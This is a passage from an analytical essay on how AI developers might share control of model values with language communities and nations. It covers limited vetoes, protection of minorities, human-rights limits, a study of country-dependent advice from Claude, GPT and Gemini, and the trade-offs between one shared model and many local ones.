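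*Living constitutions* asks anyone who designs such a process to state how much power it gives people, on a scale from participation for show through consultation to control. Stating this would at least be honest, but a developer could also give up control of a few specific decisions. For example, it could let a community's representatives delay the launch of a product in their language, and it could publish a reason whenever it rejects one of their proposals.

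Even a limited veto can deprive speakers of useful help. If representatives block a Hula chatbot over its advice on marriage, a Hula speaker who only wanted help with a medical form loses the chatbot too. The veto could therefore cover specific uses and expire unless the representatives renew it. It would also be easier to justify if ordinary speakers could challenge it.

### Minorities and human rights

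Giving a nation more influence over a model can make things worse for its minorities. A majority might vote for a charter that treats a minority's religion as superstition or its language as bad grammar. The same problem can occur within a small community, where elders might have authority over a charter that mostly affects young women.

*Living constitutions* offers a partial answer, since a group that loses every revision can use the recorded minority positions to show that it keeps losing, but the record doesn't change the outcome. Developers can also test a model separately for smaller groups, though Wu and Bodhwani point out that the results become less certain as the groups get smaller. It would also help if every user could switch from the community's version to the common default without asking anyone. A young woman who disagreed with the elders would then have an alternative, if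 she knew it existed.

Some majority views also conflict with human rights. *Examining Constitutional AI*, by Skeadas, Levine and colleagues, recommends that Anthropic's charter cite the United Nations' guiding principles on business and human rights, along with other human rights law. Limits would then come from public agreements and not just from a company's opinion. Local law would be a weaker basis. In one *CoVal* prompt, a manager asks how to avoid hiring women for leadership roles without getting sued. Participants wanted the model to warn about the legal risk and challenge the stereotype. In a country where such discrimination is legal, the model would have no legal risk to warn about and could only challenge the stereotype.

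Human rights work better as a limit than as a goal to maximise. Pourdavood notes that the principles behind Claude included choosing the response that most supports freedom and equality, and argues that this pushes answers to the end of a survey's scale. In the earlier example, a limit would stop the model from helping the parents take away their daughter's passport, but would not require it to tell her to accept the job. Some cases would still be hard, such as when the parents ask how to persuade her to stay, but the developer would have to override far fewer local norms.

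### Guessing values from a country

Adjusting advice to the user's country might make a model seem more respectful. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to advise users from ten countries on ten dilemmas about subjects such as arranged marriage, duty to parents and questioning a doctor. Two other language models then scored the advice from 1 (putting the group first) to 5 (putting the individual first).

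Adding a sentence such as "I am from India" made the advice of all three models less individualist, by about 0.5 standard deviations for Claude and up to 1.2 for Gemini. When users named their country, writing in that country's language instead of English made Claude's advice less individualist and Gemini's more individualist, with no clear change for GPT-5.4.

This seems to contradict Pourdavood, who found that stating a country made almost no difference. Part of the reason may be that Jeripity Venkata's baseline was a small set of English prompts that counted only as American. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that this partly mixes up the effect of naming a country with differences between countries. The studies also tested different versions of Claude and measured different things. If Claude tells an Indian user to take the job but spends longer on how to reassure her parents, the advice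 could score as less individualist even though the recommendation is the same. It is therefore fairly likely that models change their emphasis for different countries, but less clear how often they change the recommendation.

Even with these changes, the advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than each country's survey answers, and 1.85 points more for Nigeria. For Japan it was 0.43 points less individualist, which Jeripity Venkata takes as a sign that the models rely on an outdated stereotype of Japanese people as group-minded. The exact gaps deserve little weight because the study had to convert survey answers to the five-point scale used for the advice, and it compared advice about arranged marriage with attitudes to divorce, though someone can disapprove of both. Japan also scored as more individualist than the United States on the survey questions the study used, so the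 choice of questions may explain some of the Japanese result.

Treating the national average as the right answer has a more basic problem. A Nigerian woman who asks whether to continue her career after marriage may be asking because she disagrees with the people around her. A model that gave her the average Nigerian view would score well in the audit but might be useless to her.

Developers should therefore use a person's country mainly to determine facts, such as which laws apply or what a landlord is likely to ask for. When the answer depends on values, the model could ask what matters to the user or describe how different people might decide. Doing this for every small question would be tedious, so the model still needs defaults. It should state these openly, because users can't correct a guess they don't know about. For the same reason, users should choose a community's adapter themselves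 rather than be assigned one based on where they live.

### Thousands of communities

Africa alone has more than 2,000 languages. A company that signed an agreement with one language community every working day would take about eight years to cover them all, and many languages have several communities that disagree. Money is less of a problem. At the rates above, 1,000 comparisons by ten speakers of each language would cost between $28 million and $90 million.

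The communities would struggle too. A language with 10,000 speakers may have only a few people who can read a contract about AI, and several companies might want their time. Even Te Hiku, which has its own engineers, can't answer every request it gets.

Standard agreements would reduce the work, as the African data licences do by offering everyone the same terms. Federations could also negotiate for many languages at once and share the cost of lawyers and test software. But a federation's leaders might have little contact with the speakers of any one language, so each community should be able to reject the federation's terms or negotiate its own.

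A developer could also start with the communities to which it has the clearest responsibility. If it wants to train on a community's recordings or advertise a product in that community's language, it should negotiate with that community first. For other languages, it could apply the common limits and tell users that no speakers of their language have tested the model. This would treat communities unequally, but waiting for 2,000 agreements would leave all of them without influence for years.

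### One shared model or many local ones

One argument for a single shared model is cost. OpenAI argues that few countries can develop the most capable models themselves and that most want to adapt the best available system. A shared model also lets the developer fix a dangerous fault for everyone at once and gives speakers of a small language access to the same medical knowledge as English speakers. Common limits on what countries can change can also protect people from their own governments. If every country could rewrite the facts, a journalist might get a different account of a massacre on each side of a border.

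OpenAI also says it doesn't want to decide what is good for society on everyone's behalf. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that training models to choose which instructions to obey based on what is good for society would put the company in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But a company still makes moral decisions when it leaves more to the user, because it sets the defaults and the limits.

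Supporters of local control object that a few companies make those decisions for everyone. Peter and Devlin argue that alignment lets powerful institutions promote their own worldview and suppress others, because these institutions decide which answers count as helpful or harmful. *Living constitutions* adds that models designed for use everywhere are in practice "fully accountable nowhere". With many locally governed models, people would know whom to complain to, and a bad decision would affect fewer users. Communities could also try different charters and learn from one another.

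Local models have serious disadvantages too. They are often less capable, and training them on local text has not reliably given them local values. A government that controls a national model can use it for propaganda; China, for example, requires models to promote "core socialist values." Most language communities are far too small to build a general chatbot, so for them a national model may be as remote as an American one.

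Several arrangements fall between these two. A company can keep control of one model and change its tone and examples for each country, which is close to OpenAI's approach in Estonia. It can share control by setting common limits based on human rights and letting communities write their own charters, own the tests and delay a launch in their language. Or it can release an open base model that communities adapt and run themselves, which gives them the most control but makes the common limits much harder to enforce.

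The best arrangement depends partly on what a community wants. A community that mainly wants a fluent assistant may be happy with a localised global model, while one that fears surveillance or the loss of its recordings has good reason to run its own. For most communities, shared control looks like the best compromise, because it gives them real influence without requiring them to build a model. The company would still own the model, so the community's right to say no would need to be in a contract, not just in the company's charter.
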